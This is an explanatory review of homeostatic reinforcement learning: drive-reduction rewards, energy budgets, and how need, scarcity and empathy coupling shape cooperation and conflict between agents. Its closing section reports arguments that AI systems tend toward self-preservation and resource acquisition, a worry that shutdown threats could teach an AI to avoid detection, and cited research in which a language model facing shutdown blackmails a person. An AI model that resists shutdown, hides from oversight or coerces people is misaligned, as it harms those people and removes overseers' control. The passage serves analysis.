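# Homeostatic drives and energy budgets as experimental variables in multi-agent reinforcement learning

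## What does it mean for an artificial agent to have needs and an energy budget?

Some artificial agents have internal quantities, such as energy or water levels, that fall over time and that the agent must keep within bounds. Researchers call these quantities homeostatic variables. Most of these agents live in small simulated worlds where they move around to find and eat food, and most learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which trains them with rewards. When several agents depend on the same food supply, an experimenter can observe whether they feed, ignore or fight each other, then change how hungry they get or how much food there is and run the simulation again.

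### Learning by reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and it receives an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what it knows of the state. Learning means adjusting that rule to increase the total reward. The method doesn't specify what the reward should be, so the designer usually decides, for example by giving a point for each apple or for reaching a door.

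Each step of delay multiplies a reward's present value by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The return is the sum of all future rewards after discounting. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 plans as though it had about a hundred steps left.

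Many tasks are divided into episodes. An episode runs until a time limit or until the agent enters a terminal state, after which it receives no more reward. The world then resets, and the agent starts again with the policy it has learned so far. In these simulations, "death" usually means only this termination and reset, so the agent keeps what it has learned and loses only the reward it would otherwise have collected. If the remaining rewards would be mostly negative, dying early is an advantage, which a designer who meant starvation as a punishment may not have intended.

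### Several learners in one world

The usual model for more than one agent is a Markov game. All the agents act at each step, the next state depends on their combined actions, and each agent has its own observation and reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), each agent learns independently and treats the others as part of its environment. Because the others are learning too, that environment keeps changing, and a policy that earned high reward early in training may earn little later, even though the rules of the world have stayed the same.

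The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists this non-stationarity among the field's main challenges. It also lists equilibrium selection (a group can settle into any of several stable combinations of policies, some worse for everybody), credit assignment (working out whose action earned the reward) and the difficulty of scaling up to many agents.

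One consequence is that learning may leave no agent better off. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) had agents harvest apples that regrow faster when more apples remain nearby. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably, and its returns rose steadily, but a group of learners stripped the field of apples. At the low point, the group's members collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start, when they moved at random.

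### An agent with ten units of energy

The apple-pickers have no bodies to maintain. Suppose instead that an agent needs energy. It can hold 10 units, starts full, spends 1 unit per step whether or not it moves, and regains 5 from a meal. Its energy is the homeostatic variable, and the preferred value, here 10, is the setpoint. A number called the drive measures how far the agent is from the setpoint, which in this case is the number of missing units. The agent also needs some reading of its own energy level, called interoception, as an input alongside what it observes of the world. In most of the experiments that follow, the agent earns reward when its drive falls.

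The agent's energy budget is the full record of the energy it gains and uses. Its metabolic need is 1 unit per step, so a full reserve lasts ten steps without food, and one 5-unit meal every five steps keeps the reserve steady. Timing also matters because the reserve holds at most 10 units. A meal eaten at level 5 restores all 5 units, while a meal eaten at level 8 restores 2 and wastes 3.

A second agent of the same kind now enters the same world, where one meal appears every four steps and one of the agents eats it at once. Together they need 2 units a step, but the world supplies 1.25. The scarcity ratio is the supply divided by the need, here 0.625. This shortage is the only source of conflict between the agents. If one agent takes every meal, it lives indefinitely and the other runs out of energy at step 10. Dividing the meals as evenly as possible delays the first death only to step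 15, after which there is enough food for the survivor.

Published experiments use the same kind of energy budget with different numbers. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, put two agents on a short strip of grid squares. Each loses 0.003 of a unit of energy per step and gains 0.1 from a meal. The setpoint is 0, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, so extreme overeating ends it just as starvation does. An agent that starts at the setpoint and never eats lasts about 333 steps, and each meal adds about 33 more. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 333 steps away carries about 3.5 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, so the prospect of starvation has little influence on the learner until its reserve is already low.

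The spending can also take a less bodily form. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) gave an energy reserve to five agents that run on language models, programs that generate text. These agents spend energy on every token (a word or piece of a word) that they produce, and earn it by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. The cost of a call to a model is

C = 0.015 · T · S^α,

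where T is the number of tokens, S the size of the model in billions of parameters, and α a setting that makes large models dearer to run. At the standard α = 0.5, a model of size 4 pays 0.03 units a token and a model of size 9 pays 0.045. The agents do not learn by reinforcement during the experiment. They adapt, so far as they do, by reading a record of the last ten rounds.

In most such designs, the agent's energy level falls even when it stands still. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) assumes more generally that an agent that takes no action drifts away from its current internal state. Doing nothing is therefore a poor policy, and the agent benefits from learning to move in search of food.

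The idea that behaviour serves an internal balance is older than reinforcement learning. The physiologist Walter Cannon used the word homeostasis for the way living bodies keep quantities such as temperature within narrow limits, and Yoshida and Man cite his book *The Wisdom of the Body* for the concept. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull based a theory of motivation on the same idea. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes Hull's need as a deviation from the body's optimum, and his drive as the process that links the need to behaviour. Five years later the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished the homeostat, a machine made of four interconnected units from Royal Air Force bomb-control equipment. Each unit had a magnet on top, and the machine searched at random for settings that would return the magnets to their central positions after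 a disturbance. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) attributes the design's failure to scale up to this random search, and replaces it with reinforcement learning that maximises survival over many steps. In 2011 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned Hull's drive into a formula for reward.

### Five things an experimenter can change

Hansen and colleagues describe their agents as living under "survival pressure". The phrase covers several quantities that an experimenter can set separately, and a result means little without knowing which of them changed.

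Raising the rate of need from 1 unit a step, as in the example, to 2 means the agent must eat twice as often. It also empties a full store in five steps instead of ten, so the need and the danger rise together unless the experimenter compensates. Such side effects are easy to miss. In one variant, Hansen and colleagues set α to 0 to remove the extra deduction for large models, so that every model loses 0.015 units per token. This change also halves the rate for the smallest models and cuts it to a third for the largest, so all five agents need less than before.

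The supply of food is separate from an agent's need for it. Hansen and colleagues cut the supply by offering 6 jobs a round instead of the standard 12, and Leibo and colleagues by making apples take longer to reappear. Either need or scarcity can be present without the other. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), a single agent has several internal levels that decay at a constant rate, but the resources around it never run out. In the apple world of Leibo and colleagues, apples are scarce, but each is worth 1 point to an agent however many it has already eaten, and an agent that finds none comes to no harm.

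Environments also differ in what happens when an agent runs out of energy. On Yoshida and Man's grid, the episode ends. In their second environment, an open field, an agent whose energy drops below −0.7 can no longer move and depends on its partner to bring food, and the episode ends only at −1. Hansen and colleagues switch an agent off at zero, and it switches on again if another agent gives it energy. Yoshida and Man call a body vulnerable when its internal state affects its ability to look after that state. This describes the immobile agent in the field well, but it fits the grid less well, because an agent there functions fully until the episode ends. The term depletion vulnerability is broader and covers both how soon an agent runs out without food and what it loses when it does.

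An experimenter can also change how much the need weighs in the reward. On the grid, Yoshida and Man multiply the reward by 100. When the need is the only source of reward, this multiplier does not change the best policy, though it may affect how quickly the agent finds it. The weight matters when the agent can also earn something else, such as points, and must decide how much hunger to accept in exchange. The language-model agents have no such weight to adjust. In their instructions, staying active is the primary motivation and maximising energy is an additional goal, and it is hard to know how the model balances the two.

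Finally, one agent's need may or may not be linked to another's. With observed need, an agent can see its partner's level but isn't affected by it. Need is coupled when the partner's drive contributes to the agent's own, in proportion to a coupling weight w. At Yoshida and Man's value of 0.5, a partner's drive counts half as much as the agent's own. Hansen and colleagues create the link through a written instruction to maximise either the agent's own energy or the group's total, and all their agents can read one another's energy levels.

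The rules of the environment can also link the agents. Yoshida and Man end the episode when either agent dies, so a partner's death stops the agent from earning any more reward, even when w is zero.

### Counting cooperation and conflict

Food sharing is the clearest sign of cooperation. In Yoshida and Man's simplest environment, one agent holds all the food. They record how often it passes food to its partner over 1,000 test steps, and how often it does so when the partner is low on energy, since feeding a full partner helps neither agent. Hansen and colleagues report what share of each agent's actions are donations and who receives them.

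Joint survival is the other common measure. Yoshida and Man count the steps for which both agents stay alive, up to 2,000 in the simplest world. Hansen and colleagues count the rounds out of 30 in which each agent is active, and the share of runs in which it shuts down at least once. Long joint survival can result from either generosity or plentiful food, so it is hard to interpret without a count of transfers.

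Conflict requires an action that harms another agent. Leibo and colleagues gave their agents a beam; two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition. They measure aggression as the number of beam actions divided by the time both players are in the game. A raw count would understate the aggression of an agent that quickly removes its opponent, since it then has nobody to attack. Even without learned aggression, the measure stays slightly above zero, because towards the end of training the agents still take one action in ten at random from a set of eight, which alone fires the beam about once in eighty steps.

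Perolat and colleagues, whose agents have a similar beam, argue that no single number can follow the state of a group, and use four:

- Efficiency is the total reward of all the agents per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. It equals 1 when all the agents earn the same. When one agent out of N takes everything it falls to 1/N, so a value of 0.5 means total inequality between two agents and something much milder among twelve.
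- Sustainability is the average time at which rewards arrive. It is low when the agents eat everything early.
- Peace is the average number of agents that are not serving a time-out.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Late in training, peace declined while efficiency and sustainability recovered, because agents in time-out were not harvesting and the apples could grow back. An experimenter who tracked only the harvest would have mistaken its recovery for cooperation, even though the agents had become more violent.

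Simulating theft requires more than simulating an attack, because one agent must already hold food and another must have an action for taking it. In the apple world, an apple turns into reward as soon as an agent touches it, so there is nothing to steal. Yoshida and Man's agents carry food, but only the carrier can pass it on.

Their agents cannot attack either. They can move, pick up food, eat it and pass it, and the worst one can do to another is let it starve. The attack count in such a world is zero whatever the agents learn, because they have no attack action. In the apple world of Leibo and colleagues, agents can fire at each other but cannot give apples away, and cooperation means not firing.

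Adding an attack action can change agents' other behavior as well as reveal hidden hostility. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies, so the option of violence had also been shaping how they harvested. The available actions also matter when interpreting the language-model experiments. Hansen and colleagues let agents use 10 units of energy to sabotage a job, making it worthless to anyone who attempted it, but only in a variant with the full 12 jobs a round. Agents could not sabotage jobs in the variant with 6 jobs a round, where one might most expect it.

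## How is a need turned into a reward that an agent can learn from?

A reinforcement learning agent receives a single reward at each step, but a body may have several levels that change at once. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) built on their shorter 2011 paper to develop a way of converting these levels into one reward. Their method first combines the deviations from all the setpoints into one drive.

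### From deviation to drive to reward

Suppose an agent has several internal variables, each with a current level h and a setpoint h\*. Its drive is

D = (Σ |h\* − h|^n)^(1/m),

where the sum runs over all the variables, and n and m are constants that the designer chooses. The reward for a step is the fall in the drive:

r(t) = D(t) − D(t+1).

With one variable and n = m = 1, this is the drive of the ten-unit agent described earlier, and a 2-unit meal that doesn't overfill the agent earns a reward of 2 however hungry it is. With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the square of the deviation from the setpoint. If the setpoint is 10, a 2-unit meal at level 4 cuts the drive from 36 to 16 and earns 20, while the same meal at level 8 cuts it from 4 to 0 and earns 4. At level 10, if the body can overfill, the meal raises the drive from 0 to 4 and gives a reward of −4. A meal therefore earns less as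 the agent fills up, which may matter when several agents compete for it.

The squared drive also makes an agent risk-averse. At level 6, a guaranteed meal of 2 units gives a reward of 12. A gamble with equal chances of 4 units and nothing offers the same food on average, but its reward is either 16 or 0, averaging 8. Keramati and Gutkin simulated a choice between two compartments with equal average outcomes, and their agent came to prefer the less risky one.

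The exponents also determine whether one need affects the reward for meeting another. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, partly because needs compete in animals (hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, for instance). With n = 4 and m = 2, an agent that is 4 units short of food and has all the water it needs gets a reward of 12 for a 2-unit meal. If it is also 6 units short of water, the same meal earns about 3.2, because thirst dominates the drive. With n = 2 and m = 1, the meal earns 12 in both cases, because each deficit adds its own square to the total. Choosing the squared drive for its simplicity therefore also removes this competition between needs.

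The drive becomes the Euclidean (straight-line) distance at m = n = 2, as the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues states. Keramati and Gutkin give m = n = 1, but at those values the formula adds up the absolute deviations, which equals the straight-line distance only when there is one variable.

In animals, the reward seems to arrive before digestion has changed the body's internal state. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates a meal's effect from its taste and smell. This would explain a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Simulated agents usually don't need such an estimate, because the program computes the reward from the actual change in their internal state.

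### Why this reward keeps an agent near its setpoint

An agent that starts with drive D(0) collects a discounted return of

[D(0) − D(1)] + γ[D(1) − D(2)] + γ²[D(2) − D(3)] + …

Each later drive appears twice. D(1), for example, is subtracted in the first bracket and comes back in the second, multiplied by γ, so its net contribution is −(1 − γ)D(1). Collecting the terms in this way gives

Σ γ^t r(t) = D(0) − (1 − γ) Σ γ^t D(t+1).

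The starting drive is fixed before the agent acts, so the agent can raise its return only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives. To do this, it must return to the setpoint quickly and stay close to it. Maximising the reward is therefore equivalent to minimising the deviation, which is the theory's central result.

The result depends on discounting. At γ = 1 the last term vanishes, and the return depends only on the first and last drives. An agent could then run down almost to nothing, recover, and earn the same return as one that stayed near its setpoint throughout. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk with a fixed start and finish, where the climbs and descents cancel on any route. They take the need for discounting as an explanation of why animals discount the future. The explanation holds only if the brain computes reward as a fall in drive, because a direct penalty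 on the drive would keep an agent near its setpoint without discounting.

Because the return includes later drives, an agent can accept a deviation now to avoid a larger one later. Keramati and Gutkin apply this to an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol after a cue. On the first day their body temperature dropped, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same response because warming reduced the total deviation over the following hours. The review by Yoshida and colleagues adds the example of fever, in which a higher temperature helps the immune system return to its normal state.

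The review also mentions a link to reward shaping, the practice of adding a reward that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. Some algebra makes the link clear. The drive-reduction reward can be split into two parts:

D(t) − D(t+1) = [D(t) − γD(t+1)] − (1 − γ)D(t+1).

The bracketed term has the standard form of a shaping reward, and the remainder is a penalty on the drive. If the episode never ends, an agent rewarded for reducing its drive has the same best policy as one penalised for being hungry. Once agents can die, the two rewards can lead to very different behaviour.

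### The missing reason to survive

Keramati and Gutkin's proof assumes that every path ends at the setpoint, where the drive is zero. Simulated agents often starve instead. If the episode stops at step T, the return contains an extra loss of γ^T D(T), equal to what the agent would lose if its drive stayed at D(T) forever. Starvation therefore brings a large loss, because the drive is high when the agent dies, but an episode that ends while the agent is full adds no extra loss.

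The following result can be derived from the identity, but Keramati and Gutkin do not report it. An agent at its setpoint has D(0) = 0, and drive can never fall below zero, so the agent can expect at most zero future reward. If its energy runs down over time, it expects less than zero. If the episode ends while the agent is at its setpoint, its future reward is exactly zero. The drive-reduction reward alone therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid the end of the episode, and even makes ending slightly better than continuing.

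The table gives returns for the same ten-unit agent, starting full, with γ = 0.99. It compares three possible rewards in three cases: an episode that ends at once, a life with a 5-unit meal every five steps, and a life without food.

| Reward at each step | Ends at once | Fed for ever | Starves at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the squared drive | 0 | −6 | −94 |
| Minus the squared drive | 0 | −598 | −359 |
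| One point for being alive | 0 | 100 | 9.6 |

Under drive reduction, eating gives a far higher return than starving, so the agent still learns to feed itself. The direct penalty gives starving a higher return than a lifetime of regular meals, because death stops the penalties. A long life has a higher return than an immediate end only when the agent gets the point for being alive.

This gap in the drive-reduction reward may do little harm when an agent is alone with its food, because the agent can die only by starving, and its drive is always high when it starves. The gap matters more when an episode can end for another reason, such as a predator or an attack by a rival. A full agent with no other reward gains nothing by running away. A hungry agent that cannot reach food would do better to die early, because its squared drive is 49 at level 3 and will be 100 by the time it starves.

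Keramati and Gutkin treat death as a region of internal states that the agent should never enter. An animal can't learn by trial that a body temperature above 45°C is fatal, so they ask whether an agent could avoid such extremes without experiencing them. Their simulated agent starts 30 units from its setpoint and moves its internal state up or down by one unit per trial. At first it moves at random, so long runs in one direction are rare. Each step away from the setpoint brings a punishment that makes the agent less likely to repeat it. In a million trials the agent never went more than 40 units from the setpoint, and among 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 trials the largest deviation was 61.

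They describe no level at which the agent dies, and its internal state changes only through its own choices. An agent with a metabolism is worse off because it drifts towards the limit while it is still searching for food, however cautiously it acts.

### Rewards based on probability, survival or a threshold

Keramati and Gutkin also give the drive a probabilistic meaning. They suppose that evolution has left each species with a usual range of internal states, and that the probability p of a state is proportional to e^(−D). The negative logarithm of this probability, known as surprise, is then the drive plus a constant. The constant cancels when one surprise value is subtracted from the next, so the reward is the same as before, and a full agent still has no reason to prolong the episode. The probabilistic interpretation adds an account of where the setpoint comes from, namely the state that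 the species occupies most often.

A survival objective replaced the random search of Ashby's homeostat, and Yoshida derives the reward for it from the probability of staying alive. The agents learn to eat food, avoid poison and keep their variables stable, in some environments from visual input. The simplest survival reward gives a point for every step alive, so an agent with full energy reserves earns the same as one that has almost run out, until one of them dies. Drive reduction instead gives an agent feedback with every meal.

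Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, reward their agents for keeping each resource above half its maximum. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. Hunger and extreme thirst reduce an agent's health, and it dies when its health reaches zero. The reward is

R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)],

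where the sign is +1 above 5 and −1 below it. According to the paper's text, the reward is positive only when all four levels are above the threshold. The printed formula is more lenient. It gives 0.5 for four levels above the threshold, 0.3 for three and 0.1 for two, and becomes negative only when three or more are below.

A healthy agent in ForageWorld receives a positive reward at every step, so it loses future reward if it dies, and it gains nothing by overeating. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that the objective correlates strongly with survival time, and their trained agents ate only about once every 95 steps. But a starving agent gets no immediate reward when its food level rises from 1 to 4. An agent with three low levels also loses 0.1 reward per step, so it would do better to die unless it can expect to recover.

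### Time without steps

In the theory's basic equation, an agent's internal state changes only when an action has an outcome. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, object that such an agent could reach its setpoint once and then do nothing forever. They also point out that counting time in steps makes the discount factor depend on the number of actions rather than how long they take.

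The first objection applies more to the equation than to Keramati and Gutkin's use of it, because their risk simulation includes the animal's normal energy expenditure. The identity also holds for any sequence of drive values, including one that rises by itself between meals.

Laurencon and colleagues let the internal state change continuously. The reward becomes the rate at which the drive is falling, r(t) = −dD/dt, and integration by parts gives a continuous version of the identity:

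V = D + ln(γ) · J.

Here V is the discounted total of future reward, D is the current drive, and J is the discounted total of future drive. Since ln(γ) is negative, the agent maximises V by minimising J. At γ = 0.99, ln(γ) is −0.01005, close to the factor of −0.01 in the discrete-time version.

Their agent starts without knowing how its body works. One neural network learns to predict how the agent's state will change, and another estimates J for each state and place. As muscle fatigue builds, the agent becomes unable to run and then to walk, and when it is tired enough it can only sleep. After training, its estimate of J was lowest near whichever resource it lacked, so it had learned where to go for each need. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues suggest a middle option, an agent that knows its own body in advance but has to learn about the world, much as people can predict when they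 will be hungry without knowing where the next meal is.

A later version, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, gives one agent two resources with setpoints of 1 and 2. Early in training, both internal levels fell to zero and then below, which the paper describes as a state of shock, but the simulation continued. By 8,000 iterations, the agent was approaching both setpoints. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to regulate itself given enough time, but not that it would have survived the learning, because many other experiments would have ended the episode at those levels.

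### What single agents have learned

An agent with several needs can have one learner for all of them or a separate learner for each. Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared the two designs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agents moved around a grid with four resources and could see only the nearest squares. Each of the four internal levels had a setpoint of 5, started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 a step. The single learner received a reward for reducing one combined drive, with n = 4 and m = 2. In the modular agent, four smaller learners each received a reward for one need. Each learner scored the possible moves, and the agent usually took the move with the highest total score. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and ran for one episode of 30,000 steps.

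The single learner needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. The modular agent matched or beat the best single learners with almost no such period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need makes the agent explore in ways that help it learn about the others. When the agent goes to water because it is thirsty, the learner responsible for food gets data from a part of the grid where it would not have sent the agent.

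Halfway through a second test, the experimenters fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above its setpoint. The single learner's control of the other three levels deteriorated and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. The paper counts this as an advantage of modularity, but the drive formula could also explain the result. With one level stuck 15 units from its setpoint, closing a 1-unit gap in another need reduces the combined drive by only about 0.002. In the modular agent, the same improvement still earns a reward of 1. The single learner may have failed because its reward for the other needs had almost disappeared. Repeating the test with a squared drive, where needs don't interact, would help separate the two explanations.

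*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) uses a more complex body, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. The robot needs two nutrients, which it gets from red and blue balls. Each nutrient level falls by 0.00015 per step, a ball restores 0.1, and the robot dies if either level leaves the range from −1 to 1. The reward is 100 times the fall in the squared drive, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort. The robot learned to walk to the balls and choose between them without a separate reward for walking or reaching food.

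The researchers then tested the trained robots on food with a fixed mixture of the two nutrients, so that eating enough of one often meant eating too much or too little of the other. How the robots compromised depended on their metabolism. When the body discarded any imbalance in the red nutrient, they regulated the blue and let their red intake vary. But robots with an ordinary metabolism moved towards the same pattern when the reward gave the blue nutrient up to 16 times the weight of the red. An observer who sees only the behaviour therefore can't tell whether the body doesn't need a nutrient or the reward hardly counts it. The averages leave out robots that died during the test.

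An agent with the right reward can still starve if it doesn't know which of its actions yield food. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, gave agents a choice of three arms, one of which held food. That arm delivered food nine times out of ten, and the food had a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step. An agent used 0.05 units of energy a step, gained 0.12 from a meal and died if its energy went more than 1 unit above or below the setpoint. Choosing arms at random yields an average of only 0.036 units a step, so an agent must keep track of the food to survive.

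Agents that could observe only their energy level did not survive long. They did much better when they could also observe their own last action and had a network with memory. A rise in energy shows that the last action worked, but an agent can learn from this only if it knows what that action was. Observing the last four energy readings helped more than observing one. Agents that received the reward as an input did best and quickly learned to survive to the 2,000-step limit. So in an experiment on sharing, an agent that lets its partner starve may lack the information it needs to help.

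### Objections to a fixed setpoint

Some biologists doubt that the body stores a target. On the settling-point view, a stable weight is the level at which opposing influences, such as appetite and energy use, balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can write an energy function for such a system and treat the function's lowest point as the setpoint, so the two descriptions are equivalent. The equivalence holds while the surroundings stay the same. If an experimenter halves the food supply, however, a settling point may fall, while an agent with a fixed setpoint has a larger drive. The two views can therefore predict different behaviour in experiments that vary scarcity.

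Another objection comes from research on allostasis, the idea that the body adjusts its targets in anticipation of what it will need. An agent can learn to prepare for a need without changing its setpoint, as the agent in the ethanol simulation did for the cold. But Keramati and Gutkin list the fixed setpoint among the limitations of their theory. They suggest that a setpoint that changes with experience could explain drug tolerance and obesity. The review by Yoshida and colleagues cites a later model of cocaine addiction that extends the theory in this direction.

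Even a fixed setpoint may not be the level an agent defends. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward for tasty food, however hungry the agent is. With a squared drive and meals of K units, this has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). An agent with a setpoint of 10 that earns a bonus of 4 for each 2-unit meal is rewarded for eating as though its setpoint were 11. The same thing happens when a designer gives an agent that already has a drive extra points for collecting food, even if the points are only meant to help it learn.

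## Do agents whose needs can be satisfied compete less than agents that always want more?

An agent with a setpoint can eat enough and leave the rest of the food for others, while an agent that earns a point for every apple always has a reason to take more. Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, a set of test environments for AI safety, that bounded needs are safer for this reason. He calls an agent's ability to stop at "enough" a "proto-cooperative heuristic", a habit that could later help it get on with other agents. Others expect agents with such needs to compete more, because an agent that can starve has a reason to seize food before anybody else does.

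### Ten units of food, or six

Suppose two agents each have a setpoint of 4 units of food, and each agent's drive is the square of the difference between that setpoint and the amount it has eaten. Both start empty, with a drive of 16. If there are 10 units of food, each agent eats 4, both drives fall to zero, and 2 units remain. A fifth unit would raise an agent's drive to 1, so neither has a reason to eat it. If the agents instead earn 1 point for every unit they eat, they eat all 10 units, and even when each has a share of 5, either can gain another point by taking a unit from the other's share.

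With 6 units, the agents can't both be full. An equal split leaves each of them 1 unit short, for a total drive of 2, while a split of 4 and 2 gives a total of 4, so sharing equally is better for the pair. Yet an agent that holds 3 units still cuts its own drive by 1 if it takes a fourth from its partner, whose drive goes up by 3. When food is short, the setpoint doesn't remove the conflict, but it does mean that taking food from a partner with an equal share leaves the pair worse off overall. Under the linear reward, the taker gains what its partner loses, so the total is 6 points however they divide the food.

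For an agent with a setpoint, the value of a unit of food depends on how much it has already eaten. The first unit is worth 7 points (the drive falls from 16 to 9), the second 5, the third 3 and the fourth 1. To make the comparison fair, let the linear agent earn 4 points per unit, so that four units are worth 16 points to either agent. If an agent loses 2 points through effort or injury each time it wins a unit by force, the linear agent fights for every unit, while the agent with a setpoint fights for three and then stops. If the loss rises to 6 points, the linear agent stops fighting, but an empty agent with a setpoint still fights for its first unit. Agents that can be satisfied are therefore less aggressive than insatiable ones when they are nearly full, but can be more aggressive when they are starving.

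Pihlakas also expects bounded needs to rule out Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that benefits so much more than anyone else from each unit of a resource that it ends up with everything. The example supports this, at least when somebody divides the food to minimise the weighted total of the two drives. An agent whose drive is weighted ten times as heavily as its partner's receives about 3.8 of the 6 units, and it never receives more than 4, however large the supply. With linear rewards weighted the same way, it would receive the whole supply.

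### Enough today and enough tomorrow

A meal satisfies an agent only briefly, because its reserve starts to fall again at the next step. The surplus lasts only if the scarcity ratio stays at 1 or above and the agents can rely on it staying there. When the supply is uncertain, an agent that isn't hungry can still gain by controlling food it will probably never eat.

Suppose one patch of food can feed an agent for a day, but each patch fails one day in ten, independently of the others, and an agent without food ends the day with a drive of 16. An agent that controls one patch has an expected drive of 1.6. A second patch lowers this to 0.16, and a third to 0.016. If the agent incurs a penalty of 0.1 for each patch it guards, it does best to guard three, because the third lowers its expected drive by 0.144 and a fourth would lower it by only 0.014. The agent then holds two more patches than it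 needs on most days, and its partner may go hungry as a result.

The setpoint still limits competition here, because the benefit of each extra patch shrinks so fast that even a small penalty for guarding stops the agent from holding more. But an agent's appetite is a poor predictor of how much it will leave for others, especially where food is least reliable.

### A body that can come to harm

Some researchers hope for a different reason that machines with needs will be peaceful. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that designers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines that regulate their own internal state, as organisms do, with self-preservation as an overarching goal. They expect such machines to have some equivalent of feelings and to cope with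 a wider range of environments. Their proposal draws on soft robotics, the building of robots from flexible materials.

A machine that cares about its own condition need not care about anyone else's. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, propose adding concern for others. They object that existing work on artificial empathy covers recognising emotions and responding correctly but leaves out affect, the felt part. They argue that such work promotes sociopathic behaviour, and that preventing it requires machines that are both vulnerable and fully empathic. In the terms used here, they think that observing a partner's need isn't enough and that the agent's own need has to be coupled to it.

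In the University of Southern California article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". She compares today's systems to human sociopaths, who learn to respond to other people's feelings in a purely intellectual way and go on harming them. Human sociopaths have bodies that can be hurt, and Crable notes that they fear repercussions for themselves, but they lack empathy. If the comparison holds, vulnerability alone achieves little, and empathy has to provide most of the restraint.

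Suppose one of the two agents divides the 6 units of food, in fractions if it likes. If it has a setpoint and ignores its partner, it keeps 4 units and leaves 2. If its partner's drive counts half as much as its own (w = 0.5), it does best to keep about 3.3 and leave 2.7, which is most of the way to an equal split. An agent with a linear reward keeps all 6 whether w is 0 or 0.5, because even at 0.5 it loses 1 point for each unit it gives away and gets back only half a point. This is a better argument for combining need with empathy than the analogy with sociopaths. It depends on the curve of the drive and not on vulnerability, since the agents in the example cannot die or lose any ability.

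Crable also describes a different use of internal variables, in which a designer could have an AI treat some of them as its "health" and arrange for undesirable actions to upset them and good actions to restore them. This would amount to rewarding good conduct. The agent would have no more stake in its partner's welfare than before, and it would avoid only the actions that the designer had thought to list.

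### Something to lose

Man and Damasio cite Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The basic AI drives*, which argues that systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help them achieve it. On this view, an agent built to need energy has a direct motive to acquire it, in addition to the motive it might have developed anyway. Crable reports a related worry that threatening to shut down an AI for violating moral principles could simply encourage it to avoid detection.

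The stakes change if an agent in the example dies when it has fewer than 3 units, losing future reward worth 20. Six units, divided equally, keep both agents alive, but five can keep only one alive. To an agent with 2 units, a third is now worth 23 instead of 3. Partial empathy no longer prevents the theft, because the partner's identical loss of 23, counted at half weight, is only 11.5. The risk of death therefore makes the agents much more dangerous to each other when there is too little food to keep both alive.

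The reward determines how far the objection extends beyond food. An agent rewarded only for reducing its drives would fight for a meal when hungry, but once full it would have no reason to resist an off switch. It would have a reason if it also earned points for staying alive, or if it had the general goal of self-preservation that Man and Damasio propose. The danger that Omohundro describes therefore applies more to Man and Damasio's design than to a plain homeostatic agent.

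There is some evidence from a language model that a threat to a system's existence can lead it to do harm. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) quotes Anthropic research on scenarios in which the threat of shutdown causes a model to blackmail a person. The researchers found that internal activity corresponding to desperation helped to cause this behaviour. However, the model had no energy budget and no setpoint to return to, and a threat of shutdown is closer to depletion vulnerability than to hunger.

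### Can agents learn to stop at enough?

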